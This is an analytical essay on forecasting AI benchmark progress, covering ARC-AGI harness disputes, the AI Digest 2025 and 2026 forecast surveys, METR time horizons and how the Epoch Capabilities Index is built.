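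The Decoder's headline compared this 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI had used the public games, while the official scores come from the semi-private ones. With the official software, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set, so the public games were apparently easier for it and the comparison favored OpenAI. ARC Prize called the public games easier in its launch paper but calls them harder in its current testing policy.

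Chollet replied that harnesses written for the benchmark remained off limits, but that general settings available to all of a company's customers were "fair game". He admitted that this could make comparisons between companies less equal, which he accepted as long as everyone reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize then began publishing two scores. One uses its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and the other uses its Provider Adapter, which relies on the developer's own way of preserving reasoning and compacting long records.

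GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With the Standard harness, its score depended heavily on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, rising from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at the four highest effort levels and 96.7% with reasoning switched off, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages, so the small differences among the adapter scores may be due to chance.

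Constantin also notes that many news outlets, including the one that published the article, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses as well as different models. But the headline's conclusion goes too far in the other direction, since Astra scored eight times as much as Sol with the Standard harness alone. Of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, the new model accounts for 55 and the adapter for 37.

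Even this division depends on the order of the steps. If OpenAI's settings had tripled Sol's score on the semi-private games, as they did on the public ones, Sol would have scored about 22%, and replacing it with Astra would account for 77 of the 92 points. A good memory helps a model more if the model can use it, so the points can't be attributed wholly to either the memory or the model.

Which score to judge a forecast by depends on what the forecast was about. Someone who predicted the best official score in April 2026 was forecasting a result with the simple setup, and the Standard harness is the closest match to that. A prediction of 60% for September was very accurate by the Standard score and 40 points too low by the adapter score. Someone who wants to know what AI can do should use the adapter score. People who take the test remember their recent thoughts, and models in commercial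 products keep their recent reasoning, so discarding a model's reasoning imposes a handicap that neither has.

For comparing current models, however, the Standard harness has become more useful, because ARC-AGI-3 is close to saturation with the adapter. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra had 100% with the adapter and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 97.5%. With the Standard harness they scored 70.3% and 49.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than both.

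A forecasting question also has to specify what happens when the organisers don't follow their own rules. ARC Prize's policy limits each run on the semi-private set to $10,000. The costs it gives for Astra runs at medium effort or above range from $17,332 to $48,090. Read literally, a question that counted only scores within the policy would exclude both the 62.7% and the 99.9%.

### Predictions and outcomes

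Chollet, ARC Prize and their critics have made many statements about the series with known dates, but they seldom gave a probability or a deadline, so few can be scored as forecasts. Later events still show which of their expectations were sound.

In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* announced that ARC-AGI-2 would be easy for people and harder for AI than the first version. As expected, AI systems scored in the single digits in March 2025. The same announcement promised to keep a Grand Prize open until someone produced an efficient open-source system that scored 85%. ARC Prize did keep it open, but from 2025 entrants had to solve the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, then guaranteed the prize to the top scorer, however low the score. The conditions for winning therefore became much stricter and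 then much looser after people had made their 2024 forecasts of when the prize would be won. Four teams passed 85%, so the guarantee made no difference.

A year later, ARC Prize wrote that reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2 was now mainly a matter of engineering, but that doing so cheaply still required "science and ideas". Over the next twelve months, the best score within the contest's limits rose from 24% to 91%. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets* attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, none decisive on its own, which sounds more like engineering than science. But the paper describes only one of the leading systems, and that system started from a much better open model than contestants had in 2025. The model may itself contain new ideas.

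ARC Prize also expected ARC-AGI-3 to "require new ideas". A model reached 99.9% in under six months, and the two settings that helped Sol so much were already in OpenAI's products. It is harder to say whether Astra itself contains a new idea. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own symbolic shorthand. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models, called this a vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), but complained that outsiders knew little about how the system worked.

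The organisation made its best prediction in the launch paper, which forecast that harnesses would improve a lot in 2026 and that the most general ideas in them would move from outside researchers' software into the developers' own systems. The second part came true so quickly that the organisation had to change its scoring rules.

Critics had better support for their claims about what ARC scores mean than for their claims about how difficult the benchmark was. In November 2025, The Decoder attributed the fall of the ARC benchmark to relentless optimisation. Poetiq conceded that its solver was specific to ARC, which fits that description. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that success on ARC was impressive but did not prove general intelligence, and he expected "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. He did not list the tasks or give a date, so nobody will be able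 to check that prediction.

Chollet was right that size alone would not solve the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In 2025 The Decoder reported his view that making models larger would no longer lead to general intelligence, and that systems had to adapt to new problems instead. ARC Prize says that the newest language models without extra reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, more than six years after its release. But a forecaster who concluded that the puzzles would stay unsolved for a long time would have been badly wrong, because developers found another way to improve models.

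### A remaining gap or a fresh zero

ARC Prize says it wants to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human intelligence, which it calls a moving target by definition. In December 2024, Chollet said general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The next month, ARC Prize wrote that future versions would shrink the gap towards zero. Since ARC Prize stated this aim before ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3 existed, it isn't moving the goalposts when it replaces a version that AI has solved. It has changed only one rule partway through a version, the rule on harnesses, and that change made the test easier for AI.

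The March 2026 results are good evidence that the versions measure different things. IntuitionLabs lists a score of 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2 that month, while the best leading model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at static puzzles had evidently not carried over to unfamiliar games. But part of this gap came from the test software. Opus 4.6 could get 97.1% on a game where its official score was zero, and OpenAI later tripled a score without changing the model. The 0.5% reflected a real weakness, but also the memory limits set by the test software and a scoring formula that pushes low results towards zero.

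AI scores near zero at first on each version of ARC-AGI because ARC Prize looks for tasks that current AI can't do. After o3, the gap between AI's score and 100% was 12 points on the first version. It was more than 90 points on the second and more than 99 on the third, though AI had improved throughout. As with adversarial filtering, a low first score therefore doesn't show that AI is far from mastering the tasks.

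People could easily draw that conclusion anyway. A press article published at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, and reposted by QOSHE as *This new benchmark could expose AI's biggest weakness* (2026), treated the low scores as evidence of a fundamental weakness. Later that spring, Son's *ARC Prize benchmark reveals AI systems score under 1%* used them to warn that people wrongly attribute humanlike intelligence to AI. After June, ARC Prize was still describing the games as easy for people and hard for "today's AI". These descriptions were all reasonable when they appeared, but they were poor guides to how AI would perform in September.

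All three quoted a level of performance without a rate of progress. None said that AI was progressing slowly, so they are only weak evidence that restarts make observers underestimate progress. The restart also misled people in the opposite direction, when the comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% made two months of progress look even faster than it was. Both mistakes come from looking at only one version or one harness. A reader who saw 83.3% on the second version next to 0.5% on the third would have known that AI was advancing quickly but still couldn't do tasks that most people find fun.

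ARC Prize argues that the skills matter outside the games. According to Faisal, it says the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, such as planning, memory and exploration. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that a model's ARC-AGI-3 score predicts how well it does mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved open mathematical problems when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

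### Three launches and a trend

The time from launch to a high score seems to have shrunk dramatically.

| Version | Launch | First score above 50% | First score of 85% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 5 years | about 5 years, over the spending limit |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | 8 months | 20 months or less |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 March 2026 | 5 months | 5 months with the adapter; not within 8 months with the Standard harness |

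Even if there were no trend, three waiting times would be in descending order one time in six. ARC-AGI-1 also had less competition at first. In 2020, 913 teams competed for $20,000 and the leading AI companies paid ARC little attention. By 2025 all four major developers reported their ARC scores, and the 2026 contests drew 8,466 teams. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for five years and then jumped within months, which looks more like a wait for reasoning models than like slow progress. Those models were already available when ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were released.

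The comparison between the second and third versions depends on the start date. ARC Prize released three of the ARC-AGI-3 games in a preview on 18 July 2025, with three more hidden for scoring, and the best entry reached 12.58% within a month. Counted from the preview, scores on the third version took more than 13 months to pass 50%, longer than on the second. Developers also had an advantage on ARC-AGI-2, because they had been practising on the same type of puzzle for years.

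The three cases justify giving a low probability to another five-year wait for a 50% score, but they don't justify a narrow forecast for a fourth version. The wait fell by a factor of about seven from the first version to the second, and by about 1.6 from the second to the third. Another drop by the larger factor would make the next wait three weeks, while a drop by the smaller one would make it about three months. If the third version's wait is measured from its preview, however, the wait grew by a factor of 1.6 from the second version to the third, and the same growth again would make the next one nearly two years.

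ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, also describe the benchmark's subject as open-ended innovation. In December 2025 ARC Prize described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction, so the new benchmark targets an ability that the organisation recently considered remote.

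Forecasters can write their questions before the first scores appear. They could ask when a model will first reach 50% on the semi-private set at a stated maximum cost, with one question for the Standard harness and another for the developer's own. ARC Prize might change the scoring formula after launch, since inventions are harder to grade than moves in a game, so forecasters would also need to specify how the questions resolve if it does.

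## One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A one-year forecast is more likely than a four-year one to reach its target date while researchers still use its benchmark. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). During those weeks OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which set records on two of the benchmarks in the survey.

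### Five benchmarks and 421 forecasters

AI Digest recruited most of the respondents through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes them as fairly junior: 73% had some experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The respondents follow AI closely and expect rapid progress, so their answers can't be treated as those of AI researchers or forecasters in general.

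Besides SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, the survey covered four benchmarks:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 that of a strong reference solution. It comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld has simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
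- FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.

The figures in the table are Epoch AI's.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Starting score after o3 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
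| Cybench | 35% | – | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On the four tests with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points. Predicting no change from the scores in the first column would have been off by an average of 40 points, or 30 if starting from the scores after o3. The respondents therefore foresaw most of the movement. Nearly two in five also gave valid 80% credible intervals. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, close to the ideal 80%.

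The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly due to luck. Respondents who answered before o3's announcement had a median about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards had one about 10 points too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people in the earlier group and 275 in the later one. Their errors nearly cancelled when Epoch AI combined the two groups. The deadline also helped. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published on 17 October 2025, put the best score on a single run at 29%. If the survey had ended that day, the forecast of 40% would have been 11 points too high.

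### The misses on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents left and found two likely reasons for the low forecast on Cybench. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard but didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected AI companies not to publish high scores, because an AI that does well at hacking competitions might attract regulators' attention.

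AI Digest had also told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the error. Respondents might have expected a different gain from a higher starting point, but at least part of the error came from the outdated record.

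Respondents argued for a high score on SWE-bench Verified because reasoning models suited the tasks, companies were working hard to do well on the test, and scores on other benchmarks had risen quickly once they reached the steep part of the curve. Many forecasts were near 90%, where people expected the test to saturate. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and was slightly puzzled that the best score stopped at 80.9%. It doubted that faulty problems were to blame, because it estimated that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty, and models had between them solved 87% of the problems at least once.

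The AI Futures Project had made a bolder forecast for the same test in *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year. According to the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the best score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The group called this surprisingly slow and included it in its overall estimate that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

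That grade depends on choices the group had to make afterwards. It first averaged within categories, such as computing power or revenue, and then across them. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, largely because seven of them concerned computing power, which had grown roughly on schedule. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was 1.04 times as fast as in the group's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The group also had made no predictions for many of the benchmarks it now considers most important, because they didn't exist when it wrote the scenario.

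### After OpenAI's audit

In February 2026, about two months after the survey's deadline, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It said that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. Its audit offers an answer to Epoch AI's puzzle. OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole test. A system that solved the other 418 problems and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. To reach the survey's median of 88%, a system had to pass 440 problems, including at least 22 flawed ones.

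Models can pass some flawed problems, partly because they have memorised relevant material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting with a particular name that the task description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from a later version of the software. Without those 31 successes, its score would have been about six points lower. Flawed tests therefore lowered scores while memorised material raised them, and nobody has measured the net effect.

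As with the Winograd schemas, the flaws in the test don't change anyone's grade. The 88% forecast was still seven points too high, and AI 2027's 85% was more than ten points too high. But neither miss is good evidence that AI's programming skill grew more slowly than people expected, and the AI Futures Project's overall grade probably slightly understates progress in 2025. The forecasters can't claim they were right about programming either, because models had memorised some solutions and their true gain may be smaller than their scores suggest. Before predicting a score near the top of a test, forecasters need to know how many of its questions have a fair answer, and Epoch AI's estimate of the error rate was too low to be a reliable guide.

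Anyone continuing the 2025 series faces a further break. In the same month as OpenAI's statement, Epoch AI began running *SWE-bench Verified* with a better harness and higher limits on how much text the models could process, which raised scores significantly. Its graph now hides the older results by default, and its page for the benchmark now labels the test "Flawed".

### Measures that changed during the year

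The other questions also had problems, some of them with the starting scores, although all the benchmarks were at most a year old when the survey opened. Epoch AI's table includes OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified, but Binksmith and colleagues say they didn't count it because they understood it to be the best of five attempts and their rules allowed only one. AI Digest updated its reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. As a result, some respondents reasoned from 55% and others from a record that would not have counted.

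FrontierMath's starting score of 24% depended partly on an estimate of what o3's run had cost, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The survey's rules excluded any result that cost more than paying people to do equally well. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027 who decided how the questions would resolve, first assumed that o3 needed $20 per problem to score 8% and $10,000 to score 25%, while people would need $200 and $1,000. Interpolating between these points, he found that the two costs were equal at a score of about 16%. He then concluded that o3 had probably been much cheaper, repeated the calculation and got 24%. The final result came from Epoch AI's own tests, in which o3 had scored only 18.7%. Using Epoch AI's scores for both, the gain after o3 was 22 points instead of 17.

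Two of the results also rest on incomplete tests. The RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the result of 1.13 comes from a run of Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. The tasks have different maximum scores, which AI Digest estimated at 1.25 to 2.53. The highest possible average is 1.82 on all seven tasks, but between 1.54 and 2.03 on five, depending on which two are missing. A forecast of 1.1 on seven tasks and a result of 1.13 on five are therefore not as close as they look. No one ran Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 on RE-Bench, which might have scored higher. According to Planned Obsolescence, Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. Counting the missing task as a failure would lower that result only from 82% to 80%.

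After Epoch AI published its analysis, OSWorld's result changed from 66.3% to 72.6%. This raised the median forecast's error from about 6 to about 13 points, so the earlier figure had made the forecasters look more accurate. The test had also changed. A major update in July 2025 altered most of the tasks, its makers later rewrote a tenth of the instructions, and another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The new result is slightly above the 72.4% that computer-science students scored on the original version, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the test changed.

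AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of four kinds of risk from its models, including their ability to persuade people. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would rise from medium to high. This forecast can't be scored because OpenAI revised its rating system in April 2025 and removed persuasion, saying it would handle that risk through other policies.

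The same rewrite affected the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected that question to resolve as ambiguous too, because OpenAI now rated only biological and chemical capabilities and did so under new rules. The final results list it as a yes, so the organisers evidently accepted the new category as a continuation of the old one. This decision gave the median respondent, who had forecast a 30% chance, a Brier score of 0.49 instead of no score. The decision is defensible, since GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard of giving useful help to people with basic training. But when a forecast depends on a company's own standard, the company can unintentionally void the question or change its meaning by revising that standard.

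### A market with new ranges

The prediction market site Manifold also ran the FrontierMath question. Traders bet on score ranges, and the highest range in the original market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, was 30 to 100%. The benchmark was still very hard, but the question was saturated once traders gave that range an 89% chance, because their bets no longer showed whether they expected a score of 35% or 90%.

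A Manifold user suggested new ranges, and the site opened a second market with the same title. Its lowest range ended at 35%, its highest began at 65%, and four narrower ranges covered the values between them. The site kept the original page, marked it "old buckets" and promised to do the same for any market in which AI exceeded expectations. It explained that starting with 20 ranges would have divided the traders' money among too many of them.

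Replacing a question this way has a clear advantage over replacing a benchmark. The test and the deadline stayed the same, so a score of 40.7% has the same meaning in both markets. People who had bet in the first market still got a result under the rules they had accepted, and nobody had to convert scores from one scale to another. The finer ranges also exposed errors. In one snapshot, traders gave the range that contained the result, 40 to 45%, a 12% chance and favoured scores of 65% or more. In another snapshot from Manifold, they gave it a 9% chance and favoured scores below 35%. The first market would have hidden these errors, because both groups could have bet on the same range for most of the year.

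Forecasters on Metaculus were also too optimistic at first. *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) at one point had a median forecast of 65.7%, with a middle half from 52% to 78.5%, though only 15 people had taken part. A later Metaculus estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%.

The new ranges didn't settle which scores should count. The first market had resolved early, based on a 32% result that OpenAI announced for its smaller model o3-mini, using its own harness. One trader objected that this was more than twice what Epoch AI had measured and that scores from different setups couldn't be compared. Another replied that the harness was part of the AI system, so a company's best setup should count. The year-end result was above 30% on Epoch AI's own tests, so the dispute didn't change this market's outcome, but it would have mattered for a question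 about when AI would first pass 30%. Epoch AI has since revised FrontierMath, and the base set now has 295 problems, so forecasters can't simply add the newest scores to the 2025 series.

### The questions for 2026

For 2026, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project gave more weight to measures that can be updated with new tests. One question is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Another is about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured in the hours a human expert would need. Respondents also forecast revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research.

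The organisers wrote rules for replacements into both questions. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* reproduces the first set. If Epoch AI changes its list of benchmarks or its method, the latest official scores count. If the change alters what the scores mean, the organisers may convert them to the old scale or declare the question ambiguous. The rules in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allow a new set of METR tasks if it is a clear successor and its tasks are about as difficult as old ones of the same length. These rules make the questions less likely to be voided, but Lifland, who again has the final say, has to make harder judgements than reading a score off a leaderboard.

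He needed the second rule almost immediately. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, and four days later METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with an expanded set of 228. The new set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. As a Manifold trader pointed out, the new set raised the estimates for models from late 2025, which makes later growth look slower. Forecasters had already submitted their answers and could not allow for this.

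The new tasks soon became too easy. METR's progress report for February described the expanded set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a notice to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The page listed three recent models, including GPT-5.5, without an estimate. In June, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by another METR team (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still described such capabilities as getting harder to measure.

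The question on the doubling time will probably still resolve. Its rule is to fit a line through the record-setting models from the twelve months before the latest record. One trader calculated early in the year that if METR never published another measurement, the answer would be 3.7 months, based on seven models released before Claude Opus 4.6. The 2026 question would then resolve mostly on data from 2025, so forecasters' scores would be a poor measure of how well they had predicted 2026.

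Even a forecast for the same year can quickly go out of date. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a separate panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the longest time horizon that AI models would reach at 80% reliability by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively, compared with a record of 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That estimate alone accounted for more than four fifths of the increase that the experts had expected by December.

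### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. She still overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her largest error was underestimating revenue. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning about $17 billion a year by December 2025, but the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. The median respondent forecast $16 billion.

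In January 2026 she published median forecasts for the end of the year, most with 20th and 80th percentiles. She expected an index score of 169 and a time horizon of 24 hours, with a range of 15 to about 40 hours. She wrote that a time horizon at the upper end would be too long for METR to measure accurately. Her median for the three companies' combined annual revenue was $110 billion, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion.

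Cotra's index forecast extended the existing trend. The best score was then 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, and she expected it to rise by 15 points by the end of 2026. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, a rise of 20 points with seven weeks of the year left. At the earlier pace, the extra five points would have taken about four months. Traders on Manifold did better in April, when their odds implied a median of about 174, but they had seen three more months of results. Cotra gave no range for the index, so it is unclear whether a five-point miss should have surprised her.

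A higher index score also doesn't show that AI had become a third more useful than she expected. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

Cotra abandoned her time-horizon forecast much sooner. Her median in January was 24 hours, and less than two months later, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she called it much too conservative. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could do tasks of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December, but doubted that METR could write enough new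 tasks to measure it. Her January median is very probably too low, though it may never be graded precisely because METR's tasks became uninformative before midyear.

Her other predictions didn't depend on a benchmark. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. The table shows how she judged them on 13 August, in a review for Planned Obsolescence.

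| Area | Task with an 80% chance | August | Task with a 20% chance | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | finish a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | not done |
| Logistics | organise a child's birthday party | unclear | organise a wedding with 100 guests | not done |
| Video | make a coherent four-minute video | not yet, but on track | make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | not done |
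| Game design | make a simple two-hour visual novel | probably done | make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | not done |
| Mathematics | solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | done | write a paper fit for a leading journal | disputed |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if they arrived at a steady rate. AI had clearly achieved two by then. Her conclusion depends on also counting the two least clear cases, the visual novel and the mathematics paper, which bring the total to four, a third more than expected. Without those two, AI would be behind schedule. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

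It is unclear whether her prediction about a mathematics paper came true, because of how she worded it. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. But her prediction specified a paper, and several people told her that AI still explained its results too badly to write one alone. She decided that AI had beaten the prediction "in spirit".

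The birthday party prediction has a different problem. Like Metaculus's question about four tests, it can't be settled unless somebody tries the task and reports the result. Cotra asked two AI models to help with the scoring. Anthropic's Fable answered that an AI had probably organised such a party without anyone documenting it, and OpenAI's Sol answered that this probably hadn't happened. Predictions about everyday tasks don't depend on a benchmark that could be replaced, but they can remain unsettled because nobody has a reason to run the test. The revenue forecast will be easier to settle once the companies' December figures are known.

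### One year against several

The one-year forecasts for 2025 look much better than the older long-range ones. Hypermind forecasters in 2021 were more than 40 points too low on MATH for 2025, and superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament gave low probabilities to the scores that AI later reached. This doesn't necessarily mean that people have become better at forecasting AI.

The first Hypermind round is a fairer comparison because its forecasts covered only ten months. Its errors averaged 13.5 points on four benchmarks, compared with 10 points on the four percentage scores in the 2025 survey. Without MATH, the Hypermind average was 5.5 points, so the older forecasters' poor reputation for one-year forecasts comes largely from missing the jump on that benchmark. An average error of 10 points in the 2025 survey is still more impressive than it would be on tests that hardly moved,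 because scores rose a great deal on all the 2025 benchmarks.

The shorter period explains much of the remaining difference from the long-range record. If a forecaster expects a score to rise by 10 points a year and it rises by 20, the forecast will be wrong by 10 points after one year and by 40 after four, even though the forecaster misjudged the pace by the same amount. Long-range forecasters also have to allow for inventions that nobody has announced. Two thirds of the 2025 respondents answered after o3 had shown what reasoning models could do, whereas the MATH forecasters of 2021 had hardly any rising scores to base their forecasts on.

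The choice of respondents may also have made the forecasts more accurate. AI Digest's readers expected fast progress, which is what happened in 2025. In a slow year, the same people's forecasts might have been far too high, as they were on SWE-bench Verified. The five benchmarks are also not five independent checks, just as MATH and MMLU were not two. One year of accurate forecasts could reflect either skill or the group's usual optimism happening to match that year's progress.

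The survey gives little reason to infer from the accurate benchmark forecasts that AI will match people at every cognitive task by 2030, the respondents' median date. The AI Futures Project remarked that, taken naively, the forecasts suggest AI is on track to do so. But respondents who expected such AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). People can agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about what the scores mean, so forecasting the scores well doesn't show who is right about their meaning.

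The most direct comparison would be with four-year forecasts for the same five tests, but nobody can make it yet because the tests all appeared in 2024. AI Digest could start collecting that evidence now by asking the same respondents to forecast index scores one year and four years ahead, then checking whether the people whose one-year forecasts are accurate also make accurate four-year forecasts.

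## Scales that join old and new benchmarks

Forecasters can compare an index score from 2026 with one from 2030 only if the tests from both years are on a single scale. Epoch AI has tried to build such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses AI models' benchmark scores to estimate both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks.

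### How the index works

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. The puzzle test ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. To go from 20% to 80%, a model's capability has to rise by about 13 points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best models would cross that range in 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Tests with shallow slopes are therefore better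 for forecasts with distant deadlines, although nobody can estimate a test's slope until a fair number of models have taken it.

Epoch AI calculates the index in four steps:

1. It collects scores from its own test runs, from independent leaderboards and from developers' reports.
2. It keeps a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that qualifies keeps its other scores too.
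3. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that make the collected scores most plausible. The result for each model is a range of values, and the index reports the average.
4. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

The fourth step is necessary because the scores don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling the differences and halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The third step uses no release dates or information about computing power, so any rise in the index over time isn't built into the method.

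*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. The benchmarks ranged from old ones such as SuperGLUE, MMLU and WinoGrande to FrontierMath. The paper used a simpler calculation than the current one and fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so one unit equals roughly 24 points on the index.

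### Two tests, four models

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 100 and its successor a difficulty of 130, and both have a slope of 0.1. Developers release four models at equal intervals, with capabilities of 90, 110, 125 and 140.

| Model | Capability | Score on the old test | Score on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | 27% | 2% |
| Second | 110 | 73% | 12% |
| Third | 125 | 92% | 38% |
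| Fourth | 140 | 98% | 73% |

Capability rose by 20, 15 and 15 points, so the pace slowed a little after the first step and then stayed the same. Someone who watched only the old test would see gains of 46, 19 and 6 points and conclude that progress was coming to a stop, while the gains of 10, 26 and 35 points on the new test make progress look as if it was speeding up sharply.

Nobody observes capability directly, so the calculation has to run backwards from the scores:

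C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

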